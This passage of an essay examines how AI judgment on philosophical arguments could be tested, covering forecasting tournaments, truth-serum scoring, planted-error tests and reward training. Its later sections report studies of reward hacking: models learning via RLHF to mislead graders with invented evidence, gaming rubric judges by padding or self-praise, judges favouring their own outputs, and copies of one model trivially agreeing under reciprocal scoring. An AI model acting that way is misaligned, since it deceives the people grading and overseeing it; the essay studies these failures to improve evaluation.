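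Company leaders' forecasts came closer than the superforecasters', but their success is also hard to interpret. They had commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whatever the evidence, so their accuracy when progress was rapid doesn't show that they reasoned better. AI researchers are a useful comparison, since they knew the field and had less commercial reason to predict rapid progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, which suggests that knowing the field did not reliably prevent people from underestimating progress.

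### From forecasts to judgment

Judging a policy requires conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely include. A minister considering a new law wants to know what will happen if it passes and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander, citing conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

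A correct conditional forecast can still mislead the minister. In Alexander's example, a forecaster may correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win an election. This could be because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad, in which case their victory wouldn't be the cause. The minister needs to know what the choice itself would cause, but only one of the two futures will happen, so no one can compare them.

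The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure what that change causes. The same method could provide an answer key for the kind of questions historians ask, such as whether an empire would have survived if it had kept its alliance. A model that answers such questions well about Freeciv may still fail with real empires, whose rules nobody has written down, but failure in the game would be a reason to distrust its explanation of why Rome fell.

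None of these tests can settle questions about values. For the hospital's decision about whether to pay kidney donors, forecasts could estimate how many more kidneys payment would bring in and how many of the donors would be poor. But two administrators could accept every forecast and still disagree about whether it is wrong to pay a poor person for a kidney.

Much of what makes a good forecaster can't be used on purely conceptual questions. There is no base rate for how often moral theories turn out to be true. Forecasters improve their calibration by finding out which of their predictions failed, and philosophers never get such results. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI came to light within 18 months because the questions resolved, but similar mistakes in ethics couldn't be shown that way. Other habits, such as looking for opposing considerations and changing one's mind in small steps,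 are more likely to carry over. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who weighed opposing considerations were more accurate, and a philosopher who does so is at least less likely to overlook a good objection.

Nobody has yet shown how large this overlap is. Comparing people's or models' forecast scores with how well they grade arguments would not settle the question, because general intelligence would help with both. A better experiment would take two copies of one model and train only one to forecast, using live questions or carefully checked past ones. Both copies would then grade the critiques that Cooper and colleagues had experts rate. If the trained copy's grades were closer to the experts' ratings, that would be good evidence that practice at forecasting helps a model judge arguments. If the training improved only its forecasting, a high score in a forecasting tournament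 would be weak evidence of how well a model judges arguments in philosophy.

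## What can be scored when no outcome will ever arrive?

Events eventually settle a forecaster's questions, but they will never settle whether a hospital may pay kidney donors, or whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the summer of 1914. Researchers can still score people on such questions by comparing their answers with other people's. They can also test the same people on problems whose answers only the examiner knows.

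### Answers that are more common than expected

Paying people to agree with the majority would encourage them to guess what the majority thinks. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a rule that avoids this, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who chose answer k scores

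ln(x_k ÷ y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j ÷ x_j)

In the first part, x_k is the share of people who chose k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The second part rewards good predictions. It sums over all possible answers j, where p_j is the person's own prediction for j, and it is zero if every prediction was right and negative otherwise. The number α sets how much the predictions count.

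Suppose everyone expects 20 per cent of the group to answer yes, and 30 per cent do. Each yes answer scores ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41, because yes was more common than predicted, and each no answer scores ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13, because no was less common than predicted.

Honesty pays under this rule because people's own opinions tell them something about the group. Suppose a large panel reads an argument that eating meat is wrong. Beforehand, everyone thinks it equally likely that 20 per cent or 60 per cent of the panel will accept it. A reader who accepts the argument should now think the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, and so expect 50 per cent of the panel to accept it. A reader who rejects it should expect about 33 per cent. Each side therefore believes that the other is underestimating its support. If everyone else is honest, readers can expect these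 points for their answers:

| | If they say they accept it | If they say they reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who really accept it | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Readers who really reject it | −0.28 | 0.05 |

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. The method might also help an editor whose referees are tempted to praise a famous author. But because it rewards sincerity, it will reward a panel for praising a bad argument if the panel sincerely admires it.

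### When a minority knows better

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two pieces of information to look for the right answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and could see why others would get it wrong. On average, the group predicted fewer "no" answers than there were. The researchers' rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the group predicted.

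Their explanation uses two possible worlds. Suppose 90 per cent of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent if it were not. People who know these figures but not which world they live in will predict a share between 60 and 90 per cent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share will be 60 per cent, lower than predicted. A majority vote would pick yes in both worlds.

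Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48 per cent, and was 14 per cent on general knowledge. On the 290 questions where the researchers also asked people how confident they were, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 24.2 per cent less often than the answer chosen by weighting votes by confidence.

The closest test to grading quality used the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had about a 30 per cent chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000. A majority vote got this right only about 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this repeated counting by accepting a high price when only about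 a quarter of the panel voted for one.

Referees who all know that outstanding papers are rare may have the same problem. The NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. An editor could ask referees to predict one another's verdicts as well as give their own, and an outstanding paper might then need fewer votes.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as historical counterfactuals and the merit of scientific work. But they tested it only on questions with known answers, such as the price of a painting, which is not the same as its merit. They also warn that the rule can do no better than the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

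The rule also treats an underestimated group as well informed. Suppose 12 per cent of a panel believe that plants are conscious, and the panel predicts 5 per cent. The rule would select "plants are conscious" as the correct answer. But the others may have guessed too low only because they had never met anyone who believed it.

### Predicting the other team

Karger and colleagues tried a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, on questions about policy. They recruited people with good forecasting records, divided them into separate teams, and paid each person for being close to the other team's median forecast.

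To find out whether this reduces accuracy, they first used questions that would later have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted quantities such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score their predictions.

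| Basis of payment | Median error, best estimates | Median error, whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better. On best estimates, the small difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. On the second measure, people scored on real outcomes did slightly but significantly better. Both groups did better than the people who were not scored.

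This result is encouraging, but the 17 superforecasters in the study were themselves competing on real outcomes, so people who tried to match them had good reason to aim for the truth. On a question that will never have an answer, each team can only try to match the other team's forecasts.

That was the situation in the second study, where 22 forecasters in two teams estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. Conditional forecasts can mislead here too, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. The researchers therefore asked forecasters to suppose that each policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference between this forecast and their ordinary one was an estimate of the policy's own effect.

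The two teams, which had no contact, ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both expected the most from a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order used together, and their combined estimate was that this would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Such close agreement doesn't show that the order was right. The forecasters' median prediction for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

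The forecasters' ranking of policies could still be roughly right if they underestimated every number by a similar proportion. Later research offers mixed support. A study of 114 European regions also found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the stay-at-home order in their study was stricter than most real ones.

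### The price of matching others

Reciprocal scoring can pay people to repeat a mistake. In the researchers' model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching the group with weight π. Their best forecast is then

(α × their own estimate + π × the group average they expect) ÷ (α + π)

Suppose someone expects 300,000 deaths but thinks the other team will say 200,000. If matching that team counts three times as much as being right, the best forecast to submit is 225,000. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that everybody's information is unbiased, so people have no reason to expect the group to be wrong. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average, they put the difference at 15 per cent.

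People might also agree on an answer that took no work. Three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century could all say zero and share the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious is enough to prevent this, since the others must then do the work to match that person. In practice, the others must also know that this person is taking part and expect hard work to lead them to the same answer.

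Philosophy poses a further difficulty, because a forecaster gains nothing from information that the other team lacks, such as the researchers' example of an article in a language few people read. Their remedy is a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. A philosopher's new objection is much less likely to occur to any of the 50, so the philosopher would do better to leave it out.

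The method may work better for grading arguments than for producing them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it to assess how insightful an explanation is. A panel of utilitarians and a panel of their opponents could read the same new objection, and each person could predict how the other panel would rate it. This split would discourage people from rating an argument by its conclusion, because the other panel would not share their bias.

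### Copies of one model

All of these methods need people who know or notice different things, but copies of one language model have the same information. At the lowest temperature, the copies give nearly the same answer, and each could predict that the others will agree. The truth serum would then give every copy a score of ln 1, or zero, whether the answer was good or bad. At higher temperatures the answers vary, but a copy in the minority still has no information that the others lack, unlike a person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

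Reciprocal scoring is even easier for copies to defeat. Karger and colleagues would prevent cheating by keeping team membership anonymous and checking how forecasters reason. But two copies of a model don't need to contact each other. Each can give the first number it generates and be fairly sure the other will give the same one.

Models from different companies would make a better panel, although they have learned from much of the same text and may share errors. A researcher could also give each copy of a single model different documents about the question. A surprising minority answer could then reflect evidence the other copies lacked. But any bias in how the model weighs evidence would still affect every copy.

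### Errors put in on purpose

Examiners can avoid the problem of shared opinions by creating the answer themselves. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

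In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of about 2.6 in the first paper. Some then had a day of teaching or a self-taught course, but training had little effect, and the averages for the later papers were only 2.7 and 3.0. These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who finds a fatal flaw may not bother to list the others.

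A reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every error, so a good test also needs sound work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both. One of its sets has 191 very hard science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. A model drafted the flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The experts also recorded which step contained the first error. The models tested, all from early 2025 or before, had to say whether each solution was sound and identify any error.

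| Model | Flawed solutions it rejected | Sound solutions it accepted | Flawed solutions where it identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 38% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 66% | 41% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution, but it also rejected most of the sound ones. GPT-4o rejected three-quarters of the flawed solutions but found the actual error in well under half. A grader who looked only at verdicts would have given GPT-4o credit for many objections that didn't identify the error.

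Another set, more relevant to philosophy, contains 314 arguments that use faulty reasoning to reach the right verdict on a computer program, such as that it has a bug. The best model identified the fault in 24 per cent of them, and human programmers in 26 per cent. In a larger set, where many of the arguments reached the wrong verdict, both managed about 60 per cent. Recchia and colleagues suggest that models find flaws more easily when the conclusion is wrong. A reader who sees that the conclusion is wrong knows there must be a mistake in the argument. Readers of philosophy rarely have this clue, except when a conclusion strikes them as absurd.

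Part of the low score may come from the test, because people often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments. A language model also judged whether each description of an error matched the experts' description, and it may have been biased toward certain wordings.

The researchers had models argue both sides of legal questions about contracts and evidence. Instead of planting errors, they asked three lawyers to mark each sentence that was wrong or misleading. Agreement between pairs of lawyers was limited, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.53. The researchers left out the sentences that just one lawyer objected to, about a fifth of the total. If experts have to find the errors, the answer key again depends on their agreement, and the test leaves out the cases that divide them.

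Someone who tests a grader by planting errors in a philosophy essay can avoid disputes over what counts as an error by choosing faults that every school would recognise. They could switch between two senses of "free", remove a premise that the conclusion needs, or cite a philosopher for the opposite of what that philosopher wrote. Giving too little weight to personal freedom would not work as a planted error, because philosophers would disagree about whether it was one. A high score would show that the grader reads carefully, which is necessary for judging philosophy, but the test would leave out much of what makes that judging difficult.

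### Rerunning history and hiding documents

Examiners can score judgments about counterfactuals by testing them in a simulation. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the tournament of 2011 to 2015, later ran a programme called FOCUS, in which people judged what would have happened in a simulated world if some event had gone differently. The organisers could make the change, rerun the simulation and score the judgment. Researchers are now preparing to test AI systems in a similar way with the game Freeciv. Karger and colleagues report that superforecasters were well calibrated on simulations of complex societies as well as on real events, which is some evidence that their skill goes beyond following the news.

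A good score in a simulation could also come from learning how the software works, a problem that a test based on real history would avoid. Researchers could give a historian seven of Wineburg's eight documents about the Battle of Lexington and ask what the missing one probably said about who stood where. For a language model, the missing document would have to be one it could not have read, such as a newly discovered letter. This would test inferences about what happened, some of which a good historian should be able to make, but not explanations of why the war began.

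### Checkable questions in a disputed field

Some philosophical questions have answers that everyone accepts. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that you will take the closed box alone. You can take the closed box or both boxes. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about which to do.

Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about what you will get. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected amounts are

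- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So this theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can bring about. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. People who disagree about which theory is correct can still agree on what each one recommends.

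DTBench, the decision theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scores models only on questions with objectively correct answers. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 of these, plus 130 unscored questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Caspar Oesterheld, a specialist in decision theory, wrote most of the 407 scored questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked every answer.

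Random guessing would score 40 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98. That is very strong evidence that it can work out what follows from a set of assumptions in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show whether the model can judge which assumptions to accept. Many of the questions concern an agent dealing with copies of itself. A model that answers them well should also be able to infer that, under reciprocal scoring, its copies will probably give the same answer it does.

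### Ideas before and after the work

A research proposal can sometimes get an outcome if somebody carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models, some written by experts and others by a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on an assigned idea and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

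As proposals, the model's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas. After the experiments, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers of the proposals had apparently given the model credit for promised results that the experiments did not produce.

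The study was small, its model is now old, and the final scores were still opinions. But the papers' reviewers could see results, and these changed their minds. A government can also get results for some policies by trying them in one city first, but no trial can show whether utilitarianism is true.

### From checkable questions to the rest

The value of these hidden answers for philosophy depends on whether people or models that do well on checkable questions also do well on uncheckable ones. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes a plan by Carl Shulman that assumes they do. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. For example, some would rely on intuitions about particular cases and others on simple general principles. The developers would find out which system did best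 in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask that one about ethics.

How much this would help depends on how closely skill on checkable questions is related to skill on uncheckable ones. Suppose developers compare 100 ways of reasoning and choose the one that does best on checkable questions. It will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average there. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.6, it should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on uncheckable questions, but if the correlation is 0.1, it should be only 0.25 above, hardly better than a method picked at random. Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because that would require answers to the uncheckable questions.

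Bentham's Bulldog argues from human history that reasoning skills do carry over to philosophy. Evolution favoured a general ability to reason, and people can now use it on Newcomb's problem, even though understanding that problem never helped their ancestors have more children. This is a good reason to expect some transfer, but equally clever people still disagree about how many boxes to take. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that better reasoning might only make people's views more coherent, so those who start with the wrong intuitions would stay wrong. He also suggests trusting conclusions on which different AI systems agree, but he expects these systems to pick up human intuitions from their training data, which would make their agreement much less informative.

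The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is more doubtful about ethics. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he points out that people who make long-range predictions can at least practise on shorter-range ones. Philosophers can see that a view has become popular, but not whether it deserved to. Carlsmith still thinks related skills are worth training, including logic, legal analysis and the calibration that forecasters learn.

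He also doubts that every philosophical question has an answer. When people ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, they are extending moral ideas to a case those ideas may not settle. There may be several reasonable ways to do this, and people may care about doing it in their own way even if none is objectively correct. Shulman's plan could then choose a good mathematician who extends moral ideas in a way that people would reject on reflection. Success in other fields is more relevant if moral questions do have objective answers, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is likely enough to plan for.

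Recent results suggest that the transfer is incomplete. In August 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on DTBench but well below it in rating arguments and keeping their opinions consistent. Three months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do that clearly reasons well, so unless models improved a great deal that autumn, something other than reasoning ability must limit its judgment of arguments.

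One likely reason is that a proof needs to succeed only once. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a computer can check the attempts, then 500 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing one. The failed attempts only take up time. A model that grades 500 essays has no such checker, so its mistakes remain in the grades. Cooper and colleagues quote a 2026 report by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that describes AI agents as exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify, but as having much worse judgment than human experts.

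Skill does not always carry over, even between checkable tasks. In the tests by Recchia and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best models at finding errors in mathematics, medicine and programs, but it did unusually badly on the legal arguments, where Anthropic's models led. Law is probably closer to ethics than programming is, so a test for philosophical graders should include checkable tasks like the legal ones.

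A model may also have a skill it does not use. Carlsmith separates the ability to do philosophy well from the disposition to do it, and expects advanced AI systems to acquire the ability eventually. Most tests with planted errors measure ability, because they tell the model to look for errors. To test disposition, the hospital could plant a contradiction in a report on kidney donation and ask a model only to summarise it. A model that finds the contradiction when asked to check the report, but leaves it out of the summary, has the skill but cannot be relied on to warn the hospital.

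## What changes when the one being graded was trained on graders' verdicts?

Someone who can talk fluently about the ethics of paying kidney donors has usually spent years reading and arguing about it. Most people who do that also get better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so their fluency is a sign of skill. A language model becomes fluent by learning to predict text, and it can sound just as expert on subjects where its judgment is poor.

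Suppose 90 per cent of skilled human writers on a subject are fluent, and 15 per cent of unskilled ones are. A reader who starts at even odds should be 86 per cent confident that a fluent writer is skilled. Now suppose 99 per cent of skilled models are fluent, and 95 per cent of unskilled ones are. A fluent page from a model should raise the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to only 51.

Training can make such signs of genuine reasoning even less reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If graders mistake a confident tone for a good argument, the model learns to sound more confident, even if nobody intends any deception.

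### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a model writes many answers to one question, and a grader's mark is the quality of the reasoning plus the polish of the prose. The two are unrelated and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for polish. If we keep the answer with the highest mark, its expected lead over the average answer is

- in quality: m × 1² ÷ √(1² + 2²)
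- in polish: m × 2² ÷ √(1² + 2²)

Here m is how many standard deviations the best mark is above the average, which depends on the number of answers.

| Answers written | Winner's lead in quality | Winner's lead in polish | Lead in quality if the grader ignored polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

The grader gave polish and quality the same weight, but polish has four times the variance, so selecting on the grades raises polish four times as fast as quality.

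Quality rises in this example, but it can fall if quality and polish compete, for instance because headings and reassuring phrases take up space that an argument needs. With a correlation of −0.6 between the two, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would be about 0.31 below average in quality. Training can have a similar effect, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues, who found that training against a reward model for too long lowered the scores from a better reward model.

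### Borrowed style and convincing mistakes

In 2023, many developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, this broad imitation did not make the models more accurate, and sometimes made them less so.

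In one example, the imitator's comparison of two machine-learning methods had an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong. Experts would probably have caught more of these mistakes than the crowd workers did. Imitation could also transfer some real ability. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question became much better at that kind, but on everything else they picked up its style far more easily than its accuracy.

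Those models had learned from ChatGPT's text, not from graders' verdicts on their own output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what training for approval adds. Their models either wrote programs or answered questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they judged correct.

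| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved correctness. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending another, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

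But the experiment with passages had a serious weakness. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained saw only short extracts, about 87 per cent of which did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests on people or the other two versions of the experiment.

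Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they withheld the passages on purpose, because busy people cannot check long references either. Even so, their figures probably overstate how much graders are misled when they have the information they need. The figures are more relevant to philosophy, where nobody can give the grader a passage containing the answer. A philosopher can at least inspect the argument, but if they cannot tell whether a crucial premise is true, they may also reward whichever side sounds more convincing.

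### Gaming a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using an LLM judge to check its answers against a rubric. Three leading models from different companies then re-marked the answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three re-markers rejected.

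With a weak judge in training, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for a claim the answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic.

The rubrics left things out, so correct marking did not solve the whole problem. The three re-markers compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the later answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the earlier ones on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On 7-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

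About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. These are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. A model can therefore gain marks by saying more, and this model's answers did say more. The researchers show only a correlation between this imbalance and the fall in quality, and the language models that re-marked the answers have faults of their own. But the explanation fits the complaint of those who graded intelligence reports, whose rubric gave marks for headings.

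Cooper and colleagues' rubric for critiques should be harder to game by adding material, because a useless extra objection does not increase the damage a critique does. It might be easier to game by being vague. Their raters tended to read good objections into text that only hinted at them, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to hint.

Models can also gain marks by praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave trained models credit for stating that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Late in one training run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The researchers then had a judge re-mark suspicious answers, with instructions not to reward such claims. Developers can fix a trick like this once somebody notices it.

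### Judges that prefer their own answers

An LLM judge may also favour text that resembles its own. To show this, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the judge's own answers are better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a computer could check, such as whether a program passes a test, and measured how often each judge wrongly marked failures as passes.

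On programming tasks, GPT-5 did this about 20 times as often for its own failures as for those of unrelated models. Part of the gap arose because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to see. Among programs that were similarly hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. On medical advice, where the researchers had to use a panel of models as the standard, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for their own medical answers.

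*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may just be misjudging a hard question, so researchers should also check how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

Hiding the author's name does not seem to do much to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. The paper suggests that judges may respond to a shared style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also identifies style as a factor in self-preference.

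Judges' bias toward related models is a particular problem when developers use the verdicts for training. A model trained on a close relative's verdicts may be rewarded for habits the two already share, and Pombal and colleagues expect this to make models exploit flawed scores sooner. Their panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. A better model is also not necessarily a better judge. Cooper and colleagues point out that heavy training to please users could harm a model's judgment, and that safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

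### Plausibility as a target and as a test

Even with better judges, philosophy would pose a deeper problem. People who start out confused can end up convinced of quite different philosophies, depending on where they begin and which arguments they meet first. Analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have all persuaded intelligent people of conflicting views. If developers train a model to say what such people find plausible, they have little assurance that it will arrive at the truth. It may only become very good at defending the views its graders already find attractive.

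Training on graders' verdicts rewards arguments that seem plausible, but arguably so does every alternative. A model that imitates great philosophers learns from books that survived because readers found them plausible, and a consistency check tests for one kind of plausibility. People also judge their own ideas by how plausible they seem, but a person is about as good at judging ideas as at inventing them. A model that is much better at inventing arguments than its graders are at judging them can make errors they cannot see. That gap could be large, since AI can already out-persuade debate champions.

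Developers could instead train a model without aiming directly at plausibility, and have an independent reason to expect it to reason well. Success in subjects where answers can be checked might provide that reason, if the skill carries over to philosophy. They could then ask people whether the model's philosophy seems plausible, to catch mistakes. If it reached absurd conclusions for bad reasons, they would know something had gone wrong.

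A test like this stops working if developers keep trying until the model passes. Suppose a careful reader accepts an unsound argument 10 per cent of the time. If the reader judges 20 independent versions, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. When a model fails, developers should therefore look for the fault in how they trained it, and they should report how many versions they tried.

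### Can graders keep pace?

Supporters of training on graders' verdicts can reply that graders are improving too. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some support for this, because training with a stronger judge did much less damage, although it still made answers worse. When judges worked without the rubric, the overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

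Developers can also keep some tests out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from another model family, whose marks never affect training. Every 20 steps, both judges grade the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks. If the training judge's marks keep rising while the second judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with a weak judge, the training score rose until about the end, while the panel's score peaked much earlier, so anyone watching only the training score would have stopped too late.

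*Rubric Dropout* also leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

These methods catch a model that has learned one judge's weaknesses, but they are less likely to catch it exploiting a weakness that both judges share, such as a preference for polish. A separate test also gradually loses its value if developers keep consulting it. Choosing the best of 100 training runs by their scores on that test has the same effect as choosing the best of 100 answers.

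Philosophy can have separate tests as well. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques, had LLM judges rate them and added some of the highest-rated ones to their dataset. Experts found that only some of these deserved their high ratings. Developers could repeat this after each round of training, with new critiques and experts whose ratings have not influenced the model. If the experts found a growing share of the top-rated critiques to be bad, the model would be learning to fool the LLM judges.

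A comment on the Forethought essay about training AI philosophers suggests also testing models on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. That could expose a model with badly mistaken views, but a model may pass because it learned the accepted answers from its training text. Another comment proposes asking whether the model's general rules of reasoning seem sound in their own right.

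Better grading methods, such as debate, are most likely to help where experts would recognise a flaw once somebody pointed it out. If experts still disagree after hours of discussion, they cannot tell developers how the model should improve.

### Does it matter that a person wrote it?

Readers who can no longer rely on the surface of a text may want to know who wrote it. In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that they are right to want this. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who produced it, but says readers have limited time and often cannot check the details, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. Expert authorship is such evidence, and Schwitzgebel therefore thinks journals should reject AI-written papers.

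Schwitzgebel's case relies on the claim that experts currently think better than language models, and that their skill affects even small choices of wording. An expert who approves a model's draft does not add the same skill, because it is easy to accept a phrase that is only approximately right. Experts also may not know everything that guides their choice of words, so they cannot check a draft for it. Schwitzgebel does not object to every use of language models in philosophy.

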